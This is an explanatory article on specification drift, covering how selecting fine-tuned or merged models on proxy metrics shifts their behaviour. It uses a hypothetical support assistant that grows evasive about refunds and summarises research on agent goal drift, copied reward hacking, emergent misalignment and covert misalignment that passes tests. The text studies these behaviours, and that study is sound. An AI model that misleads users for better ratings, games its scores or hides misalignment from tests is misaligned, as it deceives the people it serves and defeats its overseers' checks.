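# Specification drift and proxy optimisation in repeated fine-tuning and model merging

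## How models are retrained, merged and selected in rounds

Specification drift is a gradual shift in an AI model's behaviour, over many rounds of improvement, away from what its developers want and towards whatever raises the score they judge it by. The specification is everything the developers want the model to do, whether or not they wrote it down. The score is the selection metric, which developers use to choose which versions of the model go on to the next round. It is nearly always a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure. Proxy optimisation means raising the proxy in ways that don't serve the specification, or that damage it.

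The subject mostly concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Such a network has billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer first sets by training the network to predict a huge body of text. Few organisations can afford this first stage, called pretraining. The later stages are cheaper, and developers repeat them often, in response to complaints, better datasets or competitors' releases. They usually start from the model already in use.

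### The common loop

Most of this repeated work has the same shape:

1. Start from the current model, $M_t$.
2. Make several variants of it, by training on different data, changing the settings or blending it with other models.
3. Score every variant with the selection metric.
4. Keep the best one (or the best few) and use it as $M_{t+1}$, the start of the next round.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of weights as a step from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. It sorts the methods by what drives the step: examples the model wrote, the model's own evaluations, or experience it gathered by acting in an environment. It deals separately with changes to the scaffold, which is the software around a model, including its prompts, memory and tools. Developers can usually change the scaffold faster than the weights and undo the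 change more easily.

The loop is older than language models. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. A team that produces millions of outputs per round can't review them all by hand, so it does most of its pruning with a numerical score.

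### A support assistant and its rating

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. Every month, engineers train several new variants, give each one a share of the live conversations, and ask customers to rate the chat from one to five stars. The engineers use the average customer rating as the selection metric, so the variant with the highest average replaces the old assistant, and next month's variants start from it.

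The shop's specification requires the assistant to keep customers happy and to be honest about refunds. If a customer is past the 30-day limit, the assistant must say so, even though customers don't enjoy hearing it.

Suppose one conversation in ten is about a refund that the customer can't have. One variant refuses plainly and averages 2.5 stars in those conversations. Another falsely says that the request is "being looked into" and averages 4.0. Both average 4.4 stars everywhere else, so their overall ratings are 4.21 and 4.36, and the shop keeps the evasive one. Nobody on the team wanted evasion or had to train for it. The variants only had to differ a little, for any reason, in cases where customers give higher ratings to replies that violate the specification.

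### How a round of training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. The shop could use a few thousand transcripts from its best human agents. The model learns whatever the transcripts have in common, including bad habits, so the choice of transcripts matters a lot.

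Good answers are often easier to recognise than to write, and preference training exploits this. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model assigns each answer a number $r$, and in the standard set-up the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

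$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a judge prefers either one is one half, and if the gap is wide, the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to be preferred. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. A reward model is estimated from a limited set of judgements, so it can be wrong, especially about answers unlike any that the judges saw.

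A program can mark some tasks without a judge, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running code against its tests. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the attempts that passed. The marks are more reliable than a reward model's scores, but they cover only what the checker tests. The shop could automatically check whether its assistant looked up the right order, but it would be much harder to write a test for whether the explanation misled the customer.

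In self-training, a model writes many answers, a filter keeps the ones with the best scores, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. The retrained model writes the next round's answers, so anything the filter favoured is already more common before the filter runs again.

Developers who make many variants rarely retrain every weight in each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the nearly 17 million in $W$. A developer can keep dozens of adapters for one base model, swap them in and out, and score them all, which is one reason rounds with many candidates are practical.

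To see how far training has moved a model, developers commonly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new model $\pi$, an old model $\pi_0$ and a given prompt, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is calculated by drawing answers $y$ from the new model, dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become less alike. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, which keeps the model near its starting point unless moving away raises the reward by more than the penalty. The KL divergence doesn't show in what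 way the model's behaviour has changed. It is also normally averaged over many prompts, so it can stay small despite a large change in how the assistant answers refund questions, if such questions are rare.

### Checkpoints, averages and merges

A training run saves copies of the model's weights as it goes, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint isn't always the best, so developers can go back to an earlier one or average several. Averaging replaces each of the billions of weights with its mean across the checkpoints. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the practice to a 2018 method called Stochastic Weight Averaging, whose inventors found that averaged checkpoints from a single run did better on new data.

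Model merging extends the idea to models with different training. The developer combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, say one good at maths and one good at Japanese, into one model without further training. The alternative is an ensemble, which runs every model and pools the answers, so each added model increases the computation needed. Running a merged model takes no more computation than running any one of the models it combines. Many merging methods work with task vectors, which *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines as the difference between a model's fine-tuned weights and the pretrained weights it started from. Adding two task vectors to the pretrained weights is a simple way to combine two skills.

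Models generally need to be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to merge well. Two networks trained separately from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging them mixes units with unrelated roles. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model keeps the units in matching roles. It also keeps the models close together, which matters because the possible damage from averaging two models grows with the square of the distance between them.

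### Where selection acts

Selection on outputs happens inside a training run, often millions of times. Reinforcement learning selects whenever some attempts at a prompt score better than others, and self-training selects by filtering outputs. The developer picks the scoring rule once, and software applies it to every output. Much of the change in the weights comes from these individual selections, which few people ever review one by one.

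Developers also select among whole models. A single run may leave dozens of checkpoints, and a team may try many learning rates, data mixtures and merge recipes (which models to combine, and in what proportions). Some teams use an evolutionary algorithm to search for recipes. It makes a batch of merges, scores them, recombines the best and repeats, which is the common loop without the training step. Scoring uses the most compute, because every candidate must be tested. Crisostomi's thesis presents MERGE³, a framework that reduces this compute by up to 50 times while preserving the quality of the merges it finds, by the thesis's own measures. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for estimating ability from a limited number of questions. A team can then try far more recipes with the same compute, but this also raises the chance that one wins because it happens to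 suit the test.

The widest form of selection happens among openly published models, and no single developer oversees it. Developers publish models online, and other people download them, fine-tune or merge them, and publish the results. Public leaderboards rank the models by benchmark score, and people looking for a starting point tend to pick from the top. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached top positions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and that toolkits such as MergeKit let people without deep expertise merge models. Each person may be choosing sensibly, but together they repeat a cycle of retraining, merging and selection, with the leaderboard as the selection metric.

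Several metrics can affect one product. If the shop built its assistant on a highly ranked open merge, leaderboard scores influenced the choice of base model, a reward model or some other scoring rule shaped its answers, and customer ratings now determine the monthly winner. The shop's engineers chose only the last of these metrics. They can find out about the others only if someone kept a record of the model's lineage, meaning the models and datasets it descends from.

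### How far the loop is automated in 2026

AI systems now do a good part of this work themselves. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous.

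*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how much of its internal AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%.

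Claude models did the rating behind this steep rise, so the estimate is itself a proxy, made by the kind of system it describes. The estimate also covers research and development as a whole, so a model that leads a quarter of the tasks isn't necessarily deciding which checkpoint to keep.

A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according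 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Automation has gone furthest where the measure of success is fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small model, and Claude has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs and times it, and tries again. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

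In a more open-ended trial, also from 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

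## What specification drift means

"Specification drift" has no settled definition, and papers use "drift" in several senses. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) uses the term for software whose written specification falls out of date because developers change the code and put off updating the document. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) defines alignment drift as a model losing behaviour it learned in earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests, when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for models that improve themselves, applies "drift" to any change in the meaning, vocabulary, format or statistical distribution of a model's outputs. None of these definitions involves a selection metric, which causes the harm in the support-assistant example.

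*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the proxy they build into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For example, a designer may want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, but program it to keep a set distance from other objects. The three levels describe a system at one moment. In specification drift, the revealed specification moves away from the ideal specification and towards the design specification over repeated rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

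### A working definition

A change in a model counts as specification drift if it meets four conditions:

1. The specification stays fixed while the behaviour changes.
2. The change builds up over repeated rounds of retraining, merging or selection.
3. The selection metric sets the direction of the change.
4. Each round's change persists into the next, through the weights or the training data that the next round starts from.

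Suppose the shop's assistant evades 5% of late refund requests in January, and the share rises by 3 percentage points a month, to 38% in December. The refund rule is the same all year, and each month's variants start from the weights of the previous month's winner. It is harder to establish whether choosing winners by customer ratings causes the rise. The engineers would need a second lineage with variants made the same way but winners picked at random. If evasion rises just as fast there, the customer ratings aren't the cause.

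A single evasive winner isn't drift. It is proxy optimisation, and it turns into drift only if later rounds build on it.

### Two readings of the effective objective

A model's effective objective is the aim that best predicts its behaviour, including when the metric and the specification disagree. By December, "get a high rating" might predict the assistant's refund answers better than "be honest about refunds". Saying that the assistant wants high ratings is a much stronger claim, though people often make it on the same evidence.

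*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's behavioural objective from a mesa-objective. A behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from watching the system act. Even a bottle cap has the useless behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective is a goal that a trained model uses internally to search through possible outputs and pick the one that scores best. Many models may run no such search, in which case they have no mesa-objective.

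Two different assistants could have won the shop's contest. One has learned to answer late refund requests with "it's being looked into". The other predicts how many stars each possible reply would earn and sends the one with the highest prediction. If both earn the same average rating, the shop can't use that rating to tell them apart.

If the shop told both assistants that trained auditors were now doing the rating and gave five stars for honest refusals, the one that predicts ratings would start refusing plainly, while the one with the habit would go on evading. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards until the doors are painted blue.

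Even the auditor test wouldn't settle the matter, because the word "auditor" might bring out a more formal and candid style that the model learned from ordinary text, without any prediction of ratings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally for caution, because observers can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, but nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. The four conditions therefore require only the behavioural reading. A claim about motives needs further evidence, such as how models respond when their beliefs about their grader change.

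### Changes whose direction the metric doesn't set

Retraining always changes a model a little, partly at random. If the shop chose its winners at random and evasion moved 3 points up or down each month, the typical net change over 11 steps would be $3\sqrt{11} \approx 10$ points. If selection moved evasion 3 points in the same direction each month, the change would be 33 points. Sampling noise adds to the variation, because two batches of answers from the same model never match exactly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates the noise first and, when the test finds no change, states how large a change it could have missed.

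Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability when new training overwrites it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. Forgetting thus depends on how far the model has moved from the base model, and it can happen even when no metric rewards it. If the shop's assistant forgot the 30-day rule while learning a new product catalogue, it would grant some refunds that customers weren't owed and refuse some that they were. Drift under customer ratings would mostly produce mistakes that customers like, such as refunds they weren't owed.

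Model collapse also happens over rounds of training, and it can happen without anyone scoring the model's outputs. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as the decline in a model's output quality when developers repeatedly train it on data that its earlier versions generated. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). Rare content disappears first. A phrase that appears once in a thousand answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, and a model that learned only from that sample would never produce it again.

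*Context Collapse* notes that at least eight definitions of collapse are in use, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) shows researchers switching between them within one paper. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models mathematically and finds that a model in them can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the data comes only from stable sources. Self-training with a filter can produce collapse and drift together, since the model narrows towards its own output while the filter determines which part of that output is kept.

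### Leaked tests and moved goalposts

Test contamination raises a model's score because test questions have leaked into its training data. The model's behaviour towards users may not change, so there may be no drift. A merged model can still inherit the inflated score from a parent model.

If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, an assistant that starts approving refunds on day 45 is following the policy. Drift is harder to detect if the shop notices what its assistant does and rewrites the policy to match. Comparing the assistant's behaviour with the latest policy would then show no drift, so the engineers need to keep the original policy.

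Customers of AI companies also see model behaviour change without doing any selection themselves. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, and "product drift" for those where the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. If the shop rented its model, either could change the refund answers overnight through a single decision by the provider, regardless of customer ratings.

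### Goal drift within one long task

An agent can also drift from its instructions during a task, without any retraining. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated stock market. A model acted as a portfolio manager with written instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was a trading quarter in which the model could buy and sell stocks. Every stock suited either that goal or the rival goal of making a profit, so each purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

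In some runs, the model received news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never a direct order to change its goal. In others, it had instructions to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 steps and then return to cutting emissions. The main goal drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that went into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2. The team ran each set-up with 20 random seeds.

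All four models drifted to some degree. When the goal was stated plainly, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful instruction cut these scores sharply. Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell those it already held.

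The most likely cause of the drift was that the model imitated its own earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The link between this effect and each model's original drift was mostly not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence suggestive.

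These models are old now. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps under pressure. Several did drift when they took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the stock-market tests.

In both studies the weights stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the earlier context. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, but the cheating mostly did not carry over to a new problem when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Either effect could contribute to specification drift if developers trained on the transcripts and their filter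 missed the bad ones.

### The argument that systems drift into misalignment

So far, the metric has paid for violations of the specification. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a forum post, consider a more worrying possibility, in which developers select for good behaviour and get bad behaviour anyway. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned system, meaning one whose aims fit its developers' intentions, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. The argument runs roughly as follows:

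1. Alignment is a very specific state. Few of the possible settings of a model's weights and memory produce it, so haphazard changes tend to lead away from it, much as a warm pot in a cold room loses its heat.
2. Developers can correct the model when their tests detect misalignment, but the tests miss some kinds.
3. Corrections remove the misalignment that the tests detect and leave the rest to accumulate. Correcting a model against a fixed test can also make the test less reliable, just as a model trained for too long against a fixed reward model learns to exploit that reward model's mistakes.
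4. After enough modifications, the system is therefore likely to be misaligned in a way that the tests can't see.

Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to this argument themselves. Misalignment that passes every test is also a very specific state, so it is unclear why models should drift towards it rather than back to alignment. They answer with a counting argument, which needs three more claims. Covertly misaligned settings of the weights must vastly outnumber aligned ones that perform equally well. A path must connect the two regions without passing through settings that perform noticeably worse, since training would keep models out of those settings. Long training must also tend to carry models into the larger region wherever they start.

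They know of no direct tests of these claims, and the indirect evidence they cite is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, which fits the hypothesis. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developer didn't train to be harmless or honest, produced mostly benign reasoning. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like a character from the pretraining text or a habit that reinforcement learning had rewarded.

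One toy model simulates 10,000 agents that become misaligned at different rates. At each step, it replaces the misaligned agents it can detect with aligned ones, whose traits it draws from the current population. The fast drifters disappear early, so alignment declines with the logarithm of the number of steps, falling roughly as much between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 10 and 20. But if the starting population has few slow drifters, a lot of hidden misalignment builds up before the decline levels off. A second toy model trains four numbers by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Its misalignment detector grows steadily more lenient, and alignment falls. A large enough penalty for fooling the detector stops the fall.

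A small experiment with real models was largely inconclusive. Fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-instruct on neutral instruction-following data hardly changed its choices between obeying the law and protecting itself. GPT-4o mini's misalignment rose and then fell, which doesn't fit the hypothesis either. Westover's working notes, *Alignment drift*, suggest also asking the model what its developers would want it to do. If it can no longer say, the training may simply have damaged it, but if it still knows and chooses otherwise, the case for real misalignment is stronger.

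Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either false or harmless in practice. Their argument relies on the counting claims because their tests fail to detect misalignment but don't reward it. The shop's problem doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because its customers rate evasive answers higher. Evasion therefore spreads whether or not evasive settings of the weights outnumber honest ones.

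### Whether "drift" is just mis-training

A commenter on the post objected to the word. In the commenter's view, if developers use reinforcement learning to make a model complete tasks and it turns out badly behaved, this is unsurprising because they trained it on a goal other than alignment.

That describes any single month at the shop quite well, but it explains less about how the months add up. If the engineers check 200 late refund requests a month, a rise in evasion from 8% to 11% is about one standard error, and they would reasonably put it down to chance. Every monthly comparison could pass this way, even though comparing December with January would show a rise of 33 points, about nine standard errors. "Mis-training" is the right word for the cause of each step, but the engineers also need a word for the total, because only a comparison with the starting point reveals it.

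The objection that such changes are no surprise is harder to sustain for ordinary task training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 dimensions of alignment while models learned new tasks. Safety, factuality and controllability were often among the hardest hit. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most damage, and caused it fastest, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers caused much smaller shifts. A developer who knew only that the goal was to do the task well could hardly have predicted that pattern. But it is too quick to call the damage specification drift unless the task score favoured it, because forgetting could produce the same losses.

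### Whether a damaged model reverts to its base

The same commenter expected broken fine-tuning to move a model back towards its pretrained base. The likely result would be "some incoherent bad behavior" rather than a coherent new goal.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best support for this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset, with stiffer springs for bigger datasets. In their theory, a disturbance changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, further training disturbs the fit to the alignment data a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. In their experiments, the effects of alignment training faded quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model neared its pretrained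 behaviour.

Reversion may be incomplete. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models which had lost their safety behaviour relearned it much faster than they first learned it, which suggests that some trace remained. That evidence calls for caution, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that apparently rapid realignment mostly vanished once they controlled for answer length.

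Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, is a tougher test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow data such as risky financial advice, then compared them with the pretrained model question by question. On 320 questions about harmfulness, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained one. The average correlation with the pretrained model's scores was 0.30, so those scores would account for only about 9% of the variation. Incoherence doesn't explain all of the bad behaviour either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes loss of capability from its definition of misalignment, and still finds models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but quite different kinds of it. The commenter could fairly answer that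 bad advice pushes a model towards new behaviour, while the claim was about fine-tuning that breaks.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers avoids that difficulty, because the training contains no bad advice. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how it changes the language in which models reason before they answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the reasoning can change without affecting the reward. They prove that such training sets no upper limit on how far a model can move from human language, measured by KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset does. In their experiments, reinforcement learning also caused more language drift than supervised fine-tuning when the task was new to the model and it couldn't find the solution in what it already knew. These models moved away from the human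 text they were pretrained on, whereas a model returning to its base would have moved closer to it.

Language drift is also hard to fit into the working definition. Separate runs from the same model and data developed different ways of writing, so the metric didn't determine which one a model ended up with. Optimising the metric may still have moved the models away from their original language, since Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They don't show how much reward a given limit would sacrifice on real tasks.

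## The mathematics of selecting on an imperfect score

The shop's assistant grows more evasive because evasive variants tend to get higher ratings. The size of the effect in one round depends mainly on how many variants the engineers compare and how closely the ratings track what the shop wants.

### Choosing the best of n

Let $S$ be a variant's score and $V$ its true value, meaning how well it serves the whole specification. Rescale both so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the variants in a round. Suppose also that they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. On a scatter plot, the variants would form a smooth oval cloud around a straight trend line. Under these assumptions,

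$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable, independent of $S$, that stands for everything about a variant's value that the score misses. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026) uses the same decomposition for studies that enrol people because a first measurement passed a cut-off.

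The engineers make $n$ variants and keep the one with the highest score. They looked only at $S$, so their choice carries no information about $\varepsilon$, which still averages zero in the winner. If $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = m(n), \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] = \rho\, m(n).$$

With ten variants, $m$ is about 1.54, so if $\rho = 0.6$ the winner's expected value is 0.92 standard deviations above average. With a hundred variants, $m$ is about 2.51 and the expected value rises to 1.50. Choosing by score therefore helps, but on average the winner's value falls short of its score by $(1-\rho)\,m(n)$, which grows with the number of variants. This is part of the reason a developer can inflate its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, by testing many variants privately and publishing the best.

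The returns also diminish quickly as the number of variants, $n$, grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives that the top score grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n}$ when the score's error is normal, so ten times as many variants bring only a modest gain. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) proves that even if only the upper tail of the scores is normal, the error in the expected maximum shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

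### A trait that lowers the score

A third trait, $T$, is candour about refunds. Customers dislike refusals, so we assume $T$ has a correlation of −0.5 with the score. The winner's expected candour is then $-0.5\,m(n)$, by the same decomposition.

| Variants compared | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +0.92 | −0.77 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +1.50 | −1.25 |
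| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.94 | −1.62 |

Candour falls even if it contributes to an assistant's value. For example, a correlation of +0.2 between candour and $V$ would be consistent with the other two correlations. If the engineers could select on value directly, the best of ten would then be 0.31 standard deviations more candid than average. Because they select on ratings, it is 0.77 standard deviations less candid. The rating and the overall value both rise, so a team that watches only those two numbers would not notice the loss of candour.

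If the variants' evasion rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a drop of 0.77 standard deviations in candour raises the evasion rate by about 3 points, the same as the monthly rise in the shop's example.

### The correlation among the survivors

Teams often keep several variants. If the engineers make a large batch and keep the top 20% by score, the survivors all have high scores, and the variance of $S$ among them drops from 1 to about 0.22. The part of $V$ that has nothing to do with $S$ varies as much as before. If selection removes a share $k$ of the score's variance, the correlation among the survivors is

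$$\rho' = \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{1-\rho^2 k}}.$$

Here $k$ is about 0.78, so a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.33. The formula is a special case of a result from Tallis (1965), which *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) restates for econometrics. The score accounts for 36% of the variation in value in the full batch, but only about 11% among the survivors. A correlation measured on ordinary models therefore overstates how well the score will rank the survivors.

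*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that a stricter cut weakens the correlation further, but only slowly when the errors are normal. In that case, a correlation of 0.6 before selection is still about 0.14 among the top one in a million.

The drop to 0.33 assumes that no new variation enters. Retraining the survivors produces variants that differ in new ways, and the correlation among those could be 0.6 again, higher, or negative.

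### From one round to many

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Let $z_i$ be the trait of variant $i$, such as its evasion rate. Let $w_i$ be the number of next-round variants that the engineers train from it, divided by the average number, so that $w$ averages one. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between its descendants' average trait and its own. The next round's average is then the mean of $w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)$, and subtracting the old average gives

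$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The covariance is the effect of selection. The other term, the transmission bias, is the change in the trait caused by retraining. If a single winner out of ten variants becomes the parent of the whole next round, the covariance is the winner's trait value minus the average of the ten. Suppose the ten variants evade 8% of late refund requests on average, the winner evades 12%, and the variants trained from it average 11%. Selection added 4 percentage points and retraining removed 1. Selection and transmission often oppose each other in biology too, according to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011).

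In the control proposed earlier, the engineers pick the winners of a second lineage at random. This makes the covariance in the equation zero on average, so only the transmission bias is left. If retraining affects both lineages alike, the difference between them estimates how much of the drift comes from selection.

Breeders use a related formula to predict how several traits will respond at once. The multivariate breeder's equation is $\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol\beta$. The matrix $\mathbf G$ holds the inherited variances and covariances of the traits, and the vector $\boldsymbol\beta$ holds the strength of direct selection on each. For score, value and candour, with selection on the score alone,

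$$\Delta\begin{pmatrix} S\\ V\\ T\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & -0.5\\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2\\ -0.5 & 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} m(n)\\ 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = m(n)\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0.6\\ -0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Candour changes even though nobody selected on it, because it covaries with the score. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* separates such indirect responses from direct ones in the flowers of *Brassica rapa*. The one-trait version of the equation omits indirect responses. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer, suggests that this omission partly explains why predicted and observed evolution often differ in the wild.

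Only inherited differences belong in $\mathbf G$. If a fifth of the variance in ratings comes from luck, such as which customers turned up, the top-left entry of $\mathbf G$ is 0.8. The best of ten would then average 1.23 instead of 1.54 with new customers. A fresh test corrects for this luck, at least until the team has reused it to make choices.

Collecting more ratings also reduces the luck. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves, for the normal case, that more noise always lowers the correlation between an assessment and the true value. But asking more of the shop's customers doesn't change their dislike of refusals. Without the luck, the correlation between ratings and value would rise from 0.6 to about 0.67, and the correlation between ratings and candour would go from −0.5 to about −0.56. Selecting on the more precise ratings would produce better assistants overall and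 remove candour faster.

If $\mathbf G$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ never changed, eleven rounds with ten variants each would raise value by about 10 standard deviations and cut candour by 8.5. That forecast is unreliable because both can change every round. Gardner (2020) argues in *Price's equation made clear* that Price's equation, too, is useful mainly as a general theory of selection and less for predicting change.

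A toy example shows how much can go wrong when the covariances change. Suppose the variants differ in competence, $C$, and flattery, $F$, which are independent of each other. Customers reward both, so the rating is $C + F$, while the shop values $C - F$. If competence has a variance of 4 and flattery a variance of 1, then

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)-\operatorname{Var}(F)}{\operatorname{Var}(C)+\operatorname{Var}(F)} = \frac{4-1}{4+1} = 0.6.$$

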